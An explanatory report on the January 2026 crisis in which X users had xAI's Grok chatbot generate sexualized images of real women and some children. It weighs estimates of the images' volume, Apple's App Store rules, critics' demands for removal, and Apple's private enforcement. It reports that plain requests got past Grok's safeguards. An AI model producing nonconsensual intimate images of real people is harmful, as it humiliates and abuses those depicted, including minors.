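# Apple, X and Grok: the criticism of Apple for keeping the apps in the App Store during the 2026 deepfake crisis

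## What was Grok doing in January 2026, and what power does Apple have over an app?

Grok is an AI chatbot that can also generate and edit images. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok and owns X, the social network formerly called Twitter. xAI became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in 2026. In the last days of December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis, underwear or sexual poses. Many of the results were nonconsensual intimate images (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without their consent. Some showed children, which raised the more serious issue of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning sexual images of minors.

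Apple was involved because iPhone owners get both X and Grok from its App Store, and Apple decides which apps the store carries. Its published rules forbid much of what Grok was producing, but Apple kept both apps in the store. US senators and campaign groups demanded that it remove them.

### From a photo to a public fake

Grok has its own account on X, @Grok, which any user could call on by mentioning it. Typically, a woman posted a photo and a stranger replied, mentioning @Grok and describing in a few words how to change the picture. Grok then posted the altered image in the same thread, where anyone could see it, including the woman and her followers. Interest surged on 31 December after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

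The person who posted the photo seldom took part in this. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies to other posts, and in 97.5% of cases the person who mentioned Grok in a reply was not the author of the original post. The sample includes people who only asked the chatbot a question, but at least a quarter of the mentions were requests for images.

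Simple, direct requests were enough to get past Grok's safeguards, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from later in January. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) similarly found in June that the companies had launched the image tool without proper safeguards.

People who objected had little recourse. A 23-year-old student told Bloomberg that she woke on New Year's Day to find that two strangers had used Grok to undress her in a photo from a local bar. She and her friends reported the images to X and heard nothing, and the images were still up when the story ran (*Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X*, The Star, 2026). A costume performer told the same reporters that she had publicly refused consent and blocked Grok, and that neither had worked.

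On X, Grok's images were public from the start. The Grok app and website work more like other chatbots, where a user makes an image in private and decides whether to share it. xAI also offered Grok Imagine there, an image and video generator launched in 2025 with a "spicy mode" for adult content (Fortune, 2026). The typical image on X showed a real person in swimwear or underwear, while AI Forensics found full nudity and sexual acts on the app and website. The overwhelming majority of the two thousand user conversations with Grok that it reviewed contained nudity or sexual activity. Outsiders cannot sample what people do in private, so this finding covers the conversations AI Forensics could reach and is weak evidence about the app's use as a whole. The Internet Watch Foundation, the UK's hotline for reports of CSAM, announced on 8 January, in *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse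 imagery, watchdog says* (2026), that its analysts had found criminal imagery of children aged 11 to 13, apparently made with Grok Imagine.

When X began to restrict the @Grok account in January, the app and the website stayed open, as Conger and colleagues reported.

### How many images

@Grok posted its images publicly on X, so outsiders could count them. Between 31 December and 8 January the account posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days. Conger and colleagues took both totals from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. On 8 January, the last day of the count, X limited the account's image generation to paying users.

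Estimates of how much of this was sexual range from 41% to 85%, but they measure different things. The lowest and most cautious comes from Conger and colleagues, who ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find images of women and one to judge whether those were sexual. They then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualized images of women. The figure does not cover sexualized images of men or children.

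Bouchaud looked at a slightly earlier week, 25 December to 1 January, most of which fell before the rush. The sample was 20,000 images requested by 8,500 users. Google's Gemini model classified them, and a manual check of 100 images supported the proportions. About 53% showed people in what Bouchaud calls minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. By 13 and 14 January, after X's first restrictions, AI Forensics put the share on X below 10%.

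The most widely repeated estimate was that Grok produced 3,002,712 sexualized images on X in the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January. It came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation. Musk had sued CCDH over its earlier research on X, so far without success. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced on X in that period. The table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows that an AI-assisted check classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualized. CCDH reached its estimate by scaling up that result.

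With a sample of that size, chance could shift the total by only about 1% either way. The total depends far more on how CCDH defined "sexualized." It counted a realistic image if it showed a person in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, or with fluid meant to look sexual, so an ordinary picture of an adult in swimwear at the beach would qualify.

The figures for children are less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and extrapolated to 23,338. Because the sample contained so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any mistakes in judging age. Bouchaud's report gives a figure of 2%, but that is the share of images showing anyone who looked 18 or younger, regardless of clothing, not the share that sexualized children. Bouchaud checked those images by hand and found 30 that showed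 young women or girls in minimal attire, some of them very young.

The comparison campaigners quoted most came from Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies social media and deepfakes. Over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, Oh counted about 6,700 images an hour from @Grok that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone, and calculated that 85% of all Grok's images were sexualized. CCDH's total gives a higher rate of about 11,400 an hour, but that is an average over eleven days, which can differ from the rate on a single day.

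Oh compared Grok's output with that of the five other leading websites for such material, which, as The Star worded it, "averaged 79 new AI undressing images per hour". That could mean 79 for all five or 79 for each. UltraViolet's open letter to Apple, *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations* (2026), and the German news site heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* both treat it as a combined total. Grok produced about 85 times as much as the five sites together if they are right, and about 17 times as much if the figure is for each site. Oh's count for Grok also includes images that were merely suggestive, which somewhat overstates the difference, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

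The researchers all counted images, not people. UltraViolet, the women's rights group that organised the letter, nevertheless shows on its website a projection onto a bridge that reads "3 MILLION VICTIMS", which CCDH's estimate cannot support. CCDH examined neither the requests nor the original photos, so, as The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* noted, it could not tell an edited photo of a real person from an image of someone Grok had invented, or know whether anyone had consented. The number of people may also differ from the number of images because one woman may appear in dozens of images and one image may show several people. For comparison, at its peak in 2023 Mr. Deepfakes, a large forum for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, or about eleven each, though Grok's ratio could be quite different. Grok still harmed a very large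 number of people on any reasonable assumption, and most of them were not famous, since public figures appeared in only 6% of Bouchaud's sample.

### What Apple can do to an app

Apple checks every new app and update before it appears in the App Store, a process it calls App Review. The developer submits the software with its description and screenshots. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025) also require the developer to give reviewers full access, including a working login if the app needs one, and to keep its servers running during the review. The developer must describe new features specifically and may not include hidden ones.

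Apple can reject a submission that breaks a rule, but the rejection applies to the version under review. If the app is already in the store, the older version can stay available to download while the developer and Apple argue about the new one. The developer can answer the reviewers, change the software and resubmit, or appeal. Reviews take longer for an app that Apple has repeatedly rejected over the same rule. Apple also promises not to delay bug fixes for an existing app over a rule violation, unless the violation concerns law or safety.

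Removing an app from the store is a much more severe step. It stops new downloads but leaves copies already on people's phones. Apple can go further and expel the developer from its developer program. A developer who loses its account for breaching Apple's code of conduct can submit a written plan of improvements, and Apple may restore the account once it has confirmed the changes.

Of the two sanctions, only removing an app from the store is visible to the public. Rejecting an update leaves the store page unchanged, so outsiders can't tell whether Apple is pressing a company hard or leaving it alone.

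Apple's control is also limited. It distributes the X and Grok apps, but Grok's website opens in any browser, including Apple's Safari. Apple points dissatisfied developers to the web in its guidelines: "For everything else, there is always the open internet." In the European Union, developers can also distribute iPhone apps through rival marketplaces or from their own websites. Apple still checks those apps, but against a shorter list of rules that leaves out those on sexual material and its general rules on user-generated content.

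Apple has a financial interest in the apps it polices. Developers who sell digital features or subscriptions inside an iPhone app must generally use Apple's in-app purchase system, and Apple keeps a commission on those payments. Apps in the US store may also link to other ways of paying. The Tech Transparency Project (TTP), the research arm of the US nonprofit Campaign for Accountability, tested apps that undress people in photos. TTP argues in *Broken Promises* that Apple and Google profit directly from such apps because they take a cut of the revenue.

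The same reasoning applies to X after it limited image generation by @Grok to paying subscribers. AI Forensics found that verified users accounted for 22% of that image generation before the change and virtually all of it afterwards. A user who subscribed in the iPhone app to keep making images would have paid Apple as well as X, but one who subscribed on X's website would not have gone through Apple's payment system.

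### The rules in January 2026

The guidelines in force during the January crisis date from 13 November 2025. They give Apple wide discretion: it says it will reject apps for anything it considers "over the line", and it defines the line with a Supreme Court justice's remark about knowing it when he sees it. Apple has changed the guidelines since, for instance in February 2026, when it told developers that apps for random or anonymous chat were no longer welcome, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple says ‘random or anonymous chat’ apps no longer welcome*.

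Under Rule 1.1, which covers objectionable content in general, apps should not include material that is offensive, insensitive, upsetting, meant to disgust, or "in exceptionally poor taste or just plain creepy". One example is mean-spirited content, especially if it is likely to humiliate, intimidate or harm a particular person. It is hard to see how a fair reading of the rule would allow digitally undressing a stranger in front of her followers.

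Rule 1.1.4 is narrower, barring only overtly sexual or pornographic material, which Apple defines as "explicit descriptions or displays of sexual organs or activities" with an erotic purpose. Much of what Grok posted on X doesn't meet that definition. Grok typically refused to produce nudes but complied with requests for revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI. A fake picture of a woman in a bikini is abusive, but it doesn't display sexual organs. The nudity and sexual acts that AI Forensics found on Grok's own app and website clearly fit the definition. Under this rule, the case against the Grok app was therefore stronger than the case against X, even though the public scandal took place on X.

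Rule 1.2 covers user-generated content. An app that carries users' posts must have a way to filter objectionable material, a way to report it and get a timely response, a way to block abusive users, and published contact details. Under the same rule, apps that "end up being used primarily for" pornography, the objectification of real people, physical threats or bullying do not belong in the store, and Apple may remove them without notice. Services that also exist on the web may still show "incidental" adult content if it is hidden by default and the user has switched it on through the website.

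The second part is hard to apply to X because of the word "primarily." Most of what people do on X has nothing to do with Grok, but by the counts of Bouchaud, CCDH and Oh, most of the images @Grok posted were sexualized. Whether X broke the rule depends on whether the rule applies to the whole app or to a single feature, which Apple's text does not specify. The standing duties have no such threshold. An app needs a working filter however small the share of abuse, and an image tool that undressed strangers on a plain request did not have an effective one.

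Apple wrote rule 1.2 with human posters in mind, but rule 4.7 covers chatbots, listing them among the kinds of software an app may offer without building them into the app itself. The developer is responsible for what such software does, must provide the same filtering, reporting and blocking, and risks rejection if the software breaks any of the guidelines. xAI's own terms, as AI Forensics noted, make users responsible for what Grok generates, but those terms would have been a weak defence under Apple's rules.

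Finally, rule 5 requires apps to obey the law wherever they are available. Apple says it will reject apps that solicit, promote or encourage crime, and will notify the authorities in extreme cases, such as when an app is found to facilitate the exploitation of children.

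## Who demanded that Apple remove X and Grok, and what were their arguments?

Three Democratic US senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, wrote to the chief executives of Apple and Google, Tim Cook and Sundar Pichai, on 9 January 2026, asking them to enforce their own rules and remove X and Grok from their app stores. Five days later, 28 campaign groups wrote to both men asking for the same thing in stronger terms. Neither man answered publicly.

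Some of the critics' arguments are much stronger than others. The hardest to judge is about another app, ICEBlock, which let people report sightings of immigration agents. Apple had removed it three months earlier, on the same day the government demanded it.

### What the two letters asked for

The senators wanted Apple and Google to remove both apps until X had dealt with the violations, so Musk could have had them restored by fixing Grok. The companies had until 23 January to respond. The letter is dated 9 January, but *Senators urged Apple and Google to remove Musk's X and Grok*, from NBC News, puts the demand on the evening of the 8th, a few hours before X restricted @Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. The letter therefore could not address the paywall, and Wyden responded to it in a separate statement the next day.

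The senators quoted Apple's bans on "offensive" or "just plain creepy" content and on overtly sexual or pornographic material. Google Play requires apps to prohibit content that facilitates the exploitation or abuse of children, or face "immediate removal", and bars apps that distribute non-consensual sexual content. The passages the senators quoted from Apple don't mention consent, so Google had even less room than Apple to argue about wording.

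The senators cited altered pictures of private citizens, including images of women being abused, hurt and killed. *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Sen. Ron Wyden's office, also cites research that found more than 70 sexualized images of children made with the Grok app since August. The senators' letter gives the number as nearly 100.

The 28 groups wrote on 14 January as part of a campaign that UltraViolet called "Get Grok Gone". The signatories include the National Organization for Women, the Consumer Federation of America, the children's advocacy group Fairplay, the liberal group MoveOn, and #TeslaTakedown, a protest movement against Musk's car company. They asked Cook to ban Grok, and to remove X as well because Grok is built into it. They set no deadline and no conditions for the apps' return.

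UltraViolet's press release, *Open Letter Signed by Coalition of 28 Organizations* (2026), suggests that the groups' staff did not all want quite the same thing. Brendan Bouffard of Fairplay called for removal "if Grok can't be made safe". Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America objected to X as a whole, which he said had become a place for harassment and propaganda and was now a "merchant of criminal activity". Apple could have answered Bouffard by checking whether Grok still undressed people, but changes to the image tool would not have satisfied Winters.

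The groups' letter includes one weak piece of evidence, a quoted text in which Grok apologised for an image of two young girls in sexualized clothing. The groups were right to put the word "admitting" in quotation marks, since a chatbot will produce an apology for almost anything on request. The text doesn't show what xAI knew. The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts, who had looked at actual images, offered much better evidence that people were using Grok to make criminal material.

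### Silence, and how critics explained it

Apple and Google did not answer NBC News's questions about the senators' letter. Satter (2026), in *Women’s, advocacy groups call on Apple, Google to drop X and Grok*, reported for Reuters on 14 January that neither company had returned repeated messages. xAI replied, "Legacy Media Lies". DiResta, a Georgetown researcher, and Szóka, the head of the think tank TechFreedom, wrote in their essay *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability* (2026) that the stores still had not responded on 29 January. Apple wrote privately to the senators the next day, a week after their deadline, and the letter became public in April.

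Writers who cover Apple criticized its silence. Elizabeth Lopatto of The Verge called Cook and Pichai "spineless cowards who are terrified of Elon Musk" in a column that several Apple bloggers quoted and endorsed. In Six Colors' *Apple cowardly still has not pulled X and Grok* (2026), Dan Moren suspected that Apple was hoping the story would blow over. He wrote that even if Apple now removed the apps, people would ask what had taken so long.

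They disagreed about the cause. John Gruber, who writes the blog Daring Fireball, thought Lopatto's anger was justified but mostly misdirected. In *‘Fuck You, Make Me’ Without Saying the Words* (2026), he argued that Cook and Pichai feared President Trump, Musk's ally, and were right to. He still wanted both apps removed. Disney had recently refused Trump's demand that it fire the television host Jimmy Kimmel and had suffered no lasting damage. Gruber thought Apple could similarly enforce its guidelines, explain why in public, and leave Musk and the administration to defend the images if they wished.

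xAI was suing Apple at the time, alleging that Apple favoured OpenAI's ChatGPT in the App Store. In *Tim Cook and Sundar Pichai Are Cowards*, a Pixel Envy blog post that borrows Lopatto's headline, Nick Heer suggested that Apple's lawyers may therefore have advised against anything that looked anticompetitive. He called this the best argument he could imagine for Apple, but still "a terrible argument". DiResta and Szóka made the broader point that Musk routinely sues his critics and his political allies open investigations into them.

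These writers inferred motives from silence, and none offered evidence from inside Apple. The lawsuit is probably their most useful explanation, because a company accused of rigging its store against Grok has good reason to put any sanction against Grok through its ordinary procedure and keep a record. But the lawsuit can't explain Google's silence, since xAI had not sued Google. Fear of Trump could explain both companies' silence, and so could an ordinary corporate dislike of commenting on individual apps.

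### The rules, the money and the paywall

The critics' best-supported argument was that Apple's own rules forbade the content, although the pornography rule that both letters cited covers only part of what appeared on X. That rule might well cover some images NBC News found, in which Grok had followed users' requests to put people in transparent or semi-transparent underwear, leaving them effectively nude. Guideline 1.1.1, on mean-spirited content, fits the rest better, and Apple had used it against ICEBlock.

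Even when its rules allow Apple to remove an app, it can instead reject the next update and demand changes, which most developers in breach would prefer. The critics therefore needed precedents for removal. NBC News noted that Apple and Google had already removed apps devoted to undressing people in photos, but those apps, unlike X, had no other purpose. The blogging site Tumblr is a closer match because it was also a general platform. Molla recalled in *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google's app store rankings* that Apple removed Tumblr in 2018 over sexualized images of children. Most Tumblr users posted nothing of the kind, so Apple could not say that it never removes a general platform over what some of its users post.

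The 28 groups accused Apple of profiting from the abuse as well as enabling it. Apple probably did profit, given its commission on in-app subscriptions, but it is hard to believe that it kept X in the store for the money. The groups said X had at least one million paying subscribers. CyberScoop's *Dems pressure Google, Apple to drop X app* cites an estimate of 1.3 to 3.7 million, which TechCrunch derived from in-app purchases. If all 3.7 million paid $10 a month through their iPhones and Apple kept 30%, it would earn about $130 million a year, against total annual sales of more than $400 billion, and only some of those subscribers wanted the image tool. The groups' moral complaint stands even if the sum is trivial to Apple.

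Moren also argued that too few customers would leave Apple over Grok to affect its income, and that anyone who did leave would have to choose Google, which was keeping the apps in its store too. If so, Apple stood to gain or lose little money, and critics had to rely on shame or regulators.

Wyden said that all X's paywall did was "make some of its users pay for the privilege of producing horrific images". The 28 groups said it only monetized abuse and would barely reduce the number of victims, because X had a million or more subscribers. The paywall did leave large gaps. Grok's own app and website and the Grok tab inside X still made sexualized fakes, and CyberScoop reported that some free users said they could still reach the feature. Reuters tested Grok on 13 January and found that it still produced bikini versions of people's photographs on demand.

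The number of deepfakes posted publicly on X did fall, as AI Forensics' mid-January figure showed. The paywall doesn't explain all of the drop, because X seems to have restricted what Grok's reply account would generate at the same time and, according to Reuters, also stopped posting the results to the public timeline. This was a real improvement for women whose followers had been seeing strangers use Grok to undress them in their own replies, but the same strangers could still make the images in private and share them themselves.

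### The claim that Apple's store is safer

Apple relies on the argument that its control of the App Store protects people, both to resist laws that would open the iPhone to rival stores and to defend itself against developers who accuse it of abusing its power over payments. The senators wrote that doing nothing about X would undermine the claims both companies make "in public and in court" that their stores are safer than direct downloads.

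Gruber (2026) thought this was a good pressure point. In Gruber's view, Apple and Google either apply their guidelines as written or enforce them according to whim and politics. Lopatto had sat through the trial in which Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, challenged Apple's control of the iPhone. Apple's side argued there that an independent games shop, which users could install through Epic, was a problem because it carried "offensive and sexualized" games. Lopatto thought those words applied far better to what Grok was making.

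Moren went too far in calling the safety argument a sham. Apple's claim is that the App Store is safer than the open web, and one bad failure doesn't make the two equally risky, since App Review also looks for malware and fraud. But in the Epic case Apple had offered sexual content as an example of what its control keeps out, so it can hardly treat the same kind of content as irrelevant when the developer is Musk. This inconsistency doesn't settle whether Apple should have removed X, but it may weaken the safety argument the next time Apple makes it to a judge or a legislature.

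The App Store's charts were also promoting the apps. Moren found X ranked first in Apple's News category and Grok third among all free apps. According to Molla, Grok had risen from 44th in the App Store the day after Christmas to fourth, and from 62nd to 13th on Google Play. The publicity presumably drove much of this rise, and the charts then showed Grok to people who had missed the news. Reece (2026), a software developer who blogs about Apple, suggested that if the companies weren't ready to ban X, "the very least they could do" was to stop recommending it through these lists. That would have let users keep the apps and given Musk little to call censorship.

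### The comparison with ICEBlock

The senators contrasted Apple's tolerance of X with its treatment of apps such as ICEBlock and Red Dot, which people used to report the locations of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents. Those apps, they wrote, "were not creating or hosting harmful or illegal content", yet Apple and Google removed them because the administration said they endangered agents. Lopatto made the comparison more harshly. In January, an ICE agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Nicole Good, a mother, and someone used Grok to undress her in a picture. Lopatto asked how Apple could defend removing ICEBlock while distributing the app used to make that image.

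Joshua Aaron, a developer in Texas, built the ICEBlock app in early 2025. Users who saw ICE agents tapped the spot on a map, which alerted other users within five miles, and the report expired after a few hours. Most of what is known about the app's dealings with Apple comes from Aaron's lawsuit against the officials who wanted it removed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, represents him. EFF's *Amended Complaint* (2026) contains one side's allegations, but it also reproduces Apple's messages.

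By that account, App Review first rejected ICEBlock, then spent about five weeks examining it. Apple's staff held several video calls with Aaron, and its lawyers joined some of the discussions. Apple approved the app in April 2025. On 30 June CNN ran a feature about ICEBlock. Senior officials attacked the app the same day, and Attorney General Pam Bondi warned Aaron that he had "better watch out". ICEBlock soon had hundreds of thousands of users. Apple kept it in the App Store for three months after the feature ran.

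On 24 September, a gunman opened fire on an ICE office in Dallas, and two detainees died. Officials said he had searched for apps that tracked agents, the Associated Press reported in *Apple removes apps that allow anonymous reporting of ICE agent sightings* (2025). Aaron's lawyers reply that nobody has produced evidence that ICEBlock or similar apps were responsible. On 2 October, the Justice Department urged Apple to remove ICEBlock, and Apple removed it and similar apps within hours, according to Welch and Strohm (2025), in *Apple Pulls ICE-Tracking Apps on Justice Department’s Urging*. ICEBlock had more than a million users by then. Wyden's press release blames pressure from the Department of Homeland Security, whose leaders had attacked the app, but the demand came from the Justice Department.

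Apple said publicly that it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks. In its notice to Aaron, Apple wrote more specifically that ICEBlock broke guideline 1.1.1 because the app's purpose was to provide officers' locations, which "can be used to harm such officers individually or as a group". Aaron replied that the app had not changed since Apple's lawyers vetted it, and asked for a phone call. The next day Apple repeated its reason but did not tell him what information it had received or which agency had supplied it.

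Apple further explained its removal of the ICEBlock app in July 2026, when it wrote to Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, that the shooting had raised concerns about agents' safety, including concerns from the administration (Sellers, 2026, *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety*). Raskin disputes the explanation and has asked for an independent review of the decision (Alvarado, 2026, *Apple Faces Scrutiny for Removing Apps Alerting Users to ICE Operations*).

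Apple's rules support the senators' comparison with ICEBlock. Apple removed ICEBlock under a clause that fits Grok's output better, and it read the clause loosely to do so. The guideline covers apps "likely" to humiliate, intimidate or harm someone, but as Aaron's lawyers point out, Apple considered only whether people *could* use ICEBlock to do harm. Grok qualifies for removal under either standard, since its output had already humiliated a great many identifiable women by January. Apple also gave Aaron no warning and no chance to make changes.

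Removal was also worse for ICEBlock than it would have been for Grok. Tsai (2025), in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*, noted that ICEBlock had no website or Android version, so removal would eventually end the service. Grok would still have had its website and, unless Google removed it too, its Android app.

The two cases differ in other ways that favour Apple. If ICEBlock's only function was the violation, Aaron could not have fixed it without abolishing the app, whereas xAI could fix Grok. Apple was also reacting to a fatal shooting when it removed ICEBlock, and it had removed similar apps before. Tsai, who writes a blog about Apple software, was surprised that ICEBlock had lasted so long, given that Apple already barred apps for sharing the locations of drunk-driving checkpoints and had removed HKmap Live, a map of police activity in Hong Kong, in 2019. However, Waze and Google Maps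 still let drivers warn each other about police speed traps, and federal officials have left them alone.

Apple ignored three months of public attacks on ICEBlock by cabinet members and acted only when the Justice Department approached it directly, so it is also misleading to say simply that Apple acted fast. X faced no comparable pressure in January, when the demands for its removal came from campaigners and three senators from the minority party, none of whom could prosecute or investigate Apple.

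That difference may explain more than the guidelines do. Aaron alleges that the government coerced Apple. The officials he is suing reply that he has failed to separate their criticism from Apple's own reasons for moderating its store. The judge had not ruled on their motion to dismiss by mid-November 2026, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*.

The creator of Eyes Up, another app that Apple removed under pressure from the administration, has had more success in court. In April 2026 a federal judge, Jorge Alonso, found that officials had "demanded, rather than requested" that Apple and Facebook censor material about ICE, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The government settled in November, according to AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026). This makes Aaron's account more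 plausible, though it doesn't prove why Apple removed ICEBlock. Before October 2025 Apple had never publicly reported removing an app at the request of the US government, though in 2024 alone it had removed more than 1,700 at the request of foreign governments.

If Aaron is right, the removal of ICEBlock shows Apple giving way to whoever holds power over it. That would make it a decision to condemn rather than a model for how Apple should have treated X. The comparison does undermine any claim by Apple to apply its rules evenly. But the case for removing Grok has to rest on what Grok did, and it was strong enough without ICEBlock.

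### The case for keeping X in the store

DiResta and Szóka argued against removal, although they were scathing about Musk. They wrote that the stores may have had good reason not to act, because Grok and X have "extensive expressive uses beyond nudification" and a ban would block those uses too. They favored safeguards against abuse over bans on image generators or speech platforms.

This is a serious objection in the case of X. People use it to follow the news, argue about politics and find work, and only a small minority asked @Grok to undress someone. Many of the victims were X users as well. Regardless of how people used X, removal would have stopped new iPhone users from installing the app and cut existing ones off from updates, including security fixes, as happened to people who had ICEBlock.

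DiResta and Szóka themselves gave the best answer to their objection, noting that X could easily get its apps back by switching off image editing until it had fixed the problem. Google had done something similar when its Gemini model generated pictures of Black and Asian Nazis, disabling image generation while it worked on a fix. On this view, lawful users would have lost the app only for as long as Musk chose to keep the feature rather than return to the store. The senators' demand that Apple remove the apps until X complied relied on the same reasoning. But Musk might have refused. He had already described pressure from the British government as an attempt to "suppress free speech", and his stubbornness in a long standoff with Apple would have hurt ordinary users.

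Musk's censorship argument has little legal force against Apple, because the First Amendment restrains the government, and a private store that drops an app is exercising its own judgment. EFF holds that online services have their own First Amendment right to curate what they carry. Pressure from officials can raise First Amendment concerns, and the senators' letter is slightly awkward because Wyden has introduced a bill with the Republican senator Ted Cruz that would let people sue officials who coerce companies into suppressing lawful speech. EFF welcomed the bill but also warns against treating every contact between government and a platform as coercion. The letter looks legitimate because it was published and the three senators had no means of punishing Apple, though the state attorneys general who later took up the matter do.

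Heer had reservations about the approach, saying that society should not leave the work of regulators and the police to private companies. Moren quoted the remark with approval, but both still wanted Apple to remove the apps because no US regulator was doing that job at the time.

The objection about lawful speech is weaker for the Grok app. Its users also do plenty that is lawful, but mostly in private, so they wouldn't have lost an audience, and they could have continued on Grok's website. The most explicit material also came from the app and website, so Apple could have removed Grok, kept X and avoided most of the harm to lawful speech. But @Grok would still have worked inside X, where strangers had been using it to undress women in front of their followers, so both letters asked Apple to remove both apps.

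## What did Apple say it had done in private?

Apple replied to the three senators on 30 January 2026, a week after their deadline. It told them it had found X and Grok in breach of its rules and had required the developers to plan better content moderation. The changes to X satisfied Apple, but it rejected an update to Grok and warned the developer that it could remove the app from the store. Apple later approved another version of Grok. The letter stayed private until mid-April, when NBC News obtained a copy and other outlets reported on it.

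Very little of Apple's own wording is public. Neither Apple nor the senators had released Apple's letter when iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* covered it. Nobody had released a reply from Google either, which had received the same demand. The senators wrote to Apple again on 18 November, this time about apps that exist to undress people. The announcement from Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026), mentions their January complaint about X and Grok but not Apple's answer to it.

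9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* contains the longest passage from the letter in the other outlets' coverage. The passage is three sentences long, with a gap after the second, and covers only the later part of the affair. The only source for the earlier part is NBC News's summary, which the other outlets repeated with small but sometimes important differences.

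### The steps Apple described

The table gives the fullest version of the sequence and separates Apple's quoted words from what reporters wrote about them.

| Step | Whose words |
|---|---|
| Apple receives complaints and sees the news coverage | Reporters' summary |
| Apple finds both apps in breach of its guidelines | Reporters' summary, though Apple's quoted words imply it |
| Apple contacts the teams behind X and Grok and requires a plan to improve content moderation | Reporters' summary |
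| Apple rejects a first Grok update | Reporters' summary, in some accounts only |
| Apple reviews "the next submissions" and decides that X has "substantially resolved its violations" but that Grok has not | Apple |
| Apple rejects the Grok submission and warns that it could remove the app | Apple |
| The developer makes further changes and Apple approves Grok's latest submission | Apple |

Apple wrote that X had resolved its violations and that Grok "remained out of compliance", which means both apps had broken its rules. Apple had not said this in public. For part of January, it was therefore distributing two apps that it considered in breach of its rules.

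The outlets disagree on when Apple reached this conclusion. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* says Apple found the violations when it reviewed xAI's submissions. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* puts the finding earlier, when Apple demanded a moderation plan. MacRumors' order is more plausible, because Apple would have had little reason to demand a plan from developers whose apps it thought were compliant.

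It is also unclear which rule Apple applied. The Next Web mentions the ban on "offensive, insensitive, upsetting" content, which opens guideline 1.1, but it doesn't quote Apple citing that guideline, and the reporter may have added the reference. In its notice to ICEBlock's developer, which his lawyers later published, Apple named the clause he had broken. If Apple sent xAI a similar notice, it has not been made public. Knowing the clause would show whether Apple objected to all sexualized images of real people or only to explicit ones.

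Apple judged the two apps separately, although both gave users access to Grok. It gives no reason for the different verdicts in the published sentences, but outside researchers' findings from January suggest one. X had restricted the public @Grok account on 8 January while the Grok app stayed open, and AI Forensics found the most explicit material on the Grok app and website. An Apple reviewer comparing the two apps in mid-January could reasonably have thought X was the better one.

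### How firm the warning was

Apple told the Grok developer to make more changes, "or the app could be removed from the App Store". Several outlets made this sound more definite. MacRumors reported that Apple had warned xAI that it "would remove" the app. heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* describes an ultimatum to both companies to adopt a package of moderation measures or be expelled.

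The published sentences from Apple's letter contain a warning only to the Grok developer, which Apple issued after rejecting a submission, not when it first made contact. Mediaite's *Apple Threatened to Drop Elon Musk’s Grok From App Store* places the warning at the same point. Apple may also have threatened X in an unquoted part of the letter, but there is no sign of this in the public part. An ultimatum would normally include a date, and the extract doesn't give one.

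The word "could" also didn't commit Apple to any action. Apple's guidelines already allowed it to remove an app that broke them, so strictly speaking, Apple was only reminding xAI of that power. But the warning went further than a plain rejection, because it also put the version already in the store at risk.

heise online's claim that Grok was close to being thrown out is harder to support. It depends on whether Apple had set a deadline or decided internally to act if the next version failed, and the quoted sentences mention neither. heise online also reported that X improved quickly while the Grok developer took its time, but Apple's words show only that X satisfied the company first.

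### One rejection or two

The accounts differ on how many times Apple rejected Grok. MacRumors describes one rejection, in which Apple found the first fix insufficient and issued the warning at the same time. *Apple threatened to remove xAI’s Grok from its App Store* (MacDailyNews, 2026) also describes one rejection. In its account, Apple reviewed both apps, found X largely fixed, and rejected the Grok update with a warning that more changes were needed.

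9to5Mac describes two rejections. Apple first rejected a Grok update whose "changes didn't go far enough". The developer then submitted revised versions of both X and Grok, and Apple accepted only one of them. PhoneArena's *Apple secretly threatened to ban Grok from the App Store* gives the same account. The Next Web is inconsistent. In the summary under its headline, Grok passes on the second submission, but the article describes two rejected versions before Apple approved one.

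Much of the disagreement is over whether "changes didn't go far enough" and "remained out of compliance" describe the same event. MacRumors treats them as one event, while 9to5Mac treats them as successive rejections. Knowing who wrote the first phrase would help, but the outlets disagree about that too. The Next Web presents it as what Apple told the developer, MacRumors presents it as what Apple wrote in the letter, and 9to5Mac puts it in quotation marks without naming a speaker. It reads more like a journalist's phrase than part of a company's formal reply to three senators, and may be NBC News's summary.

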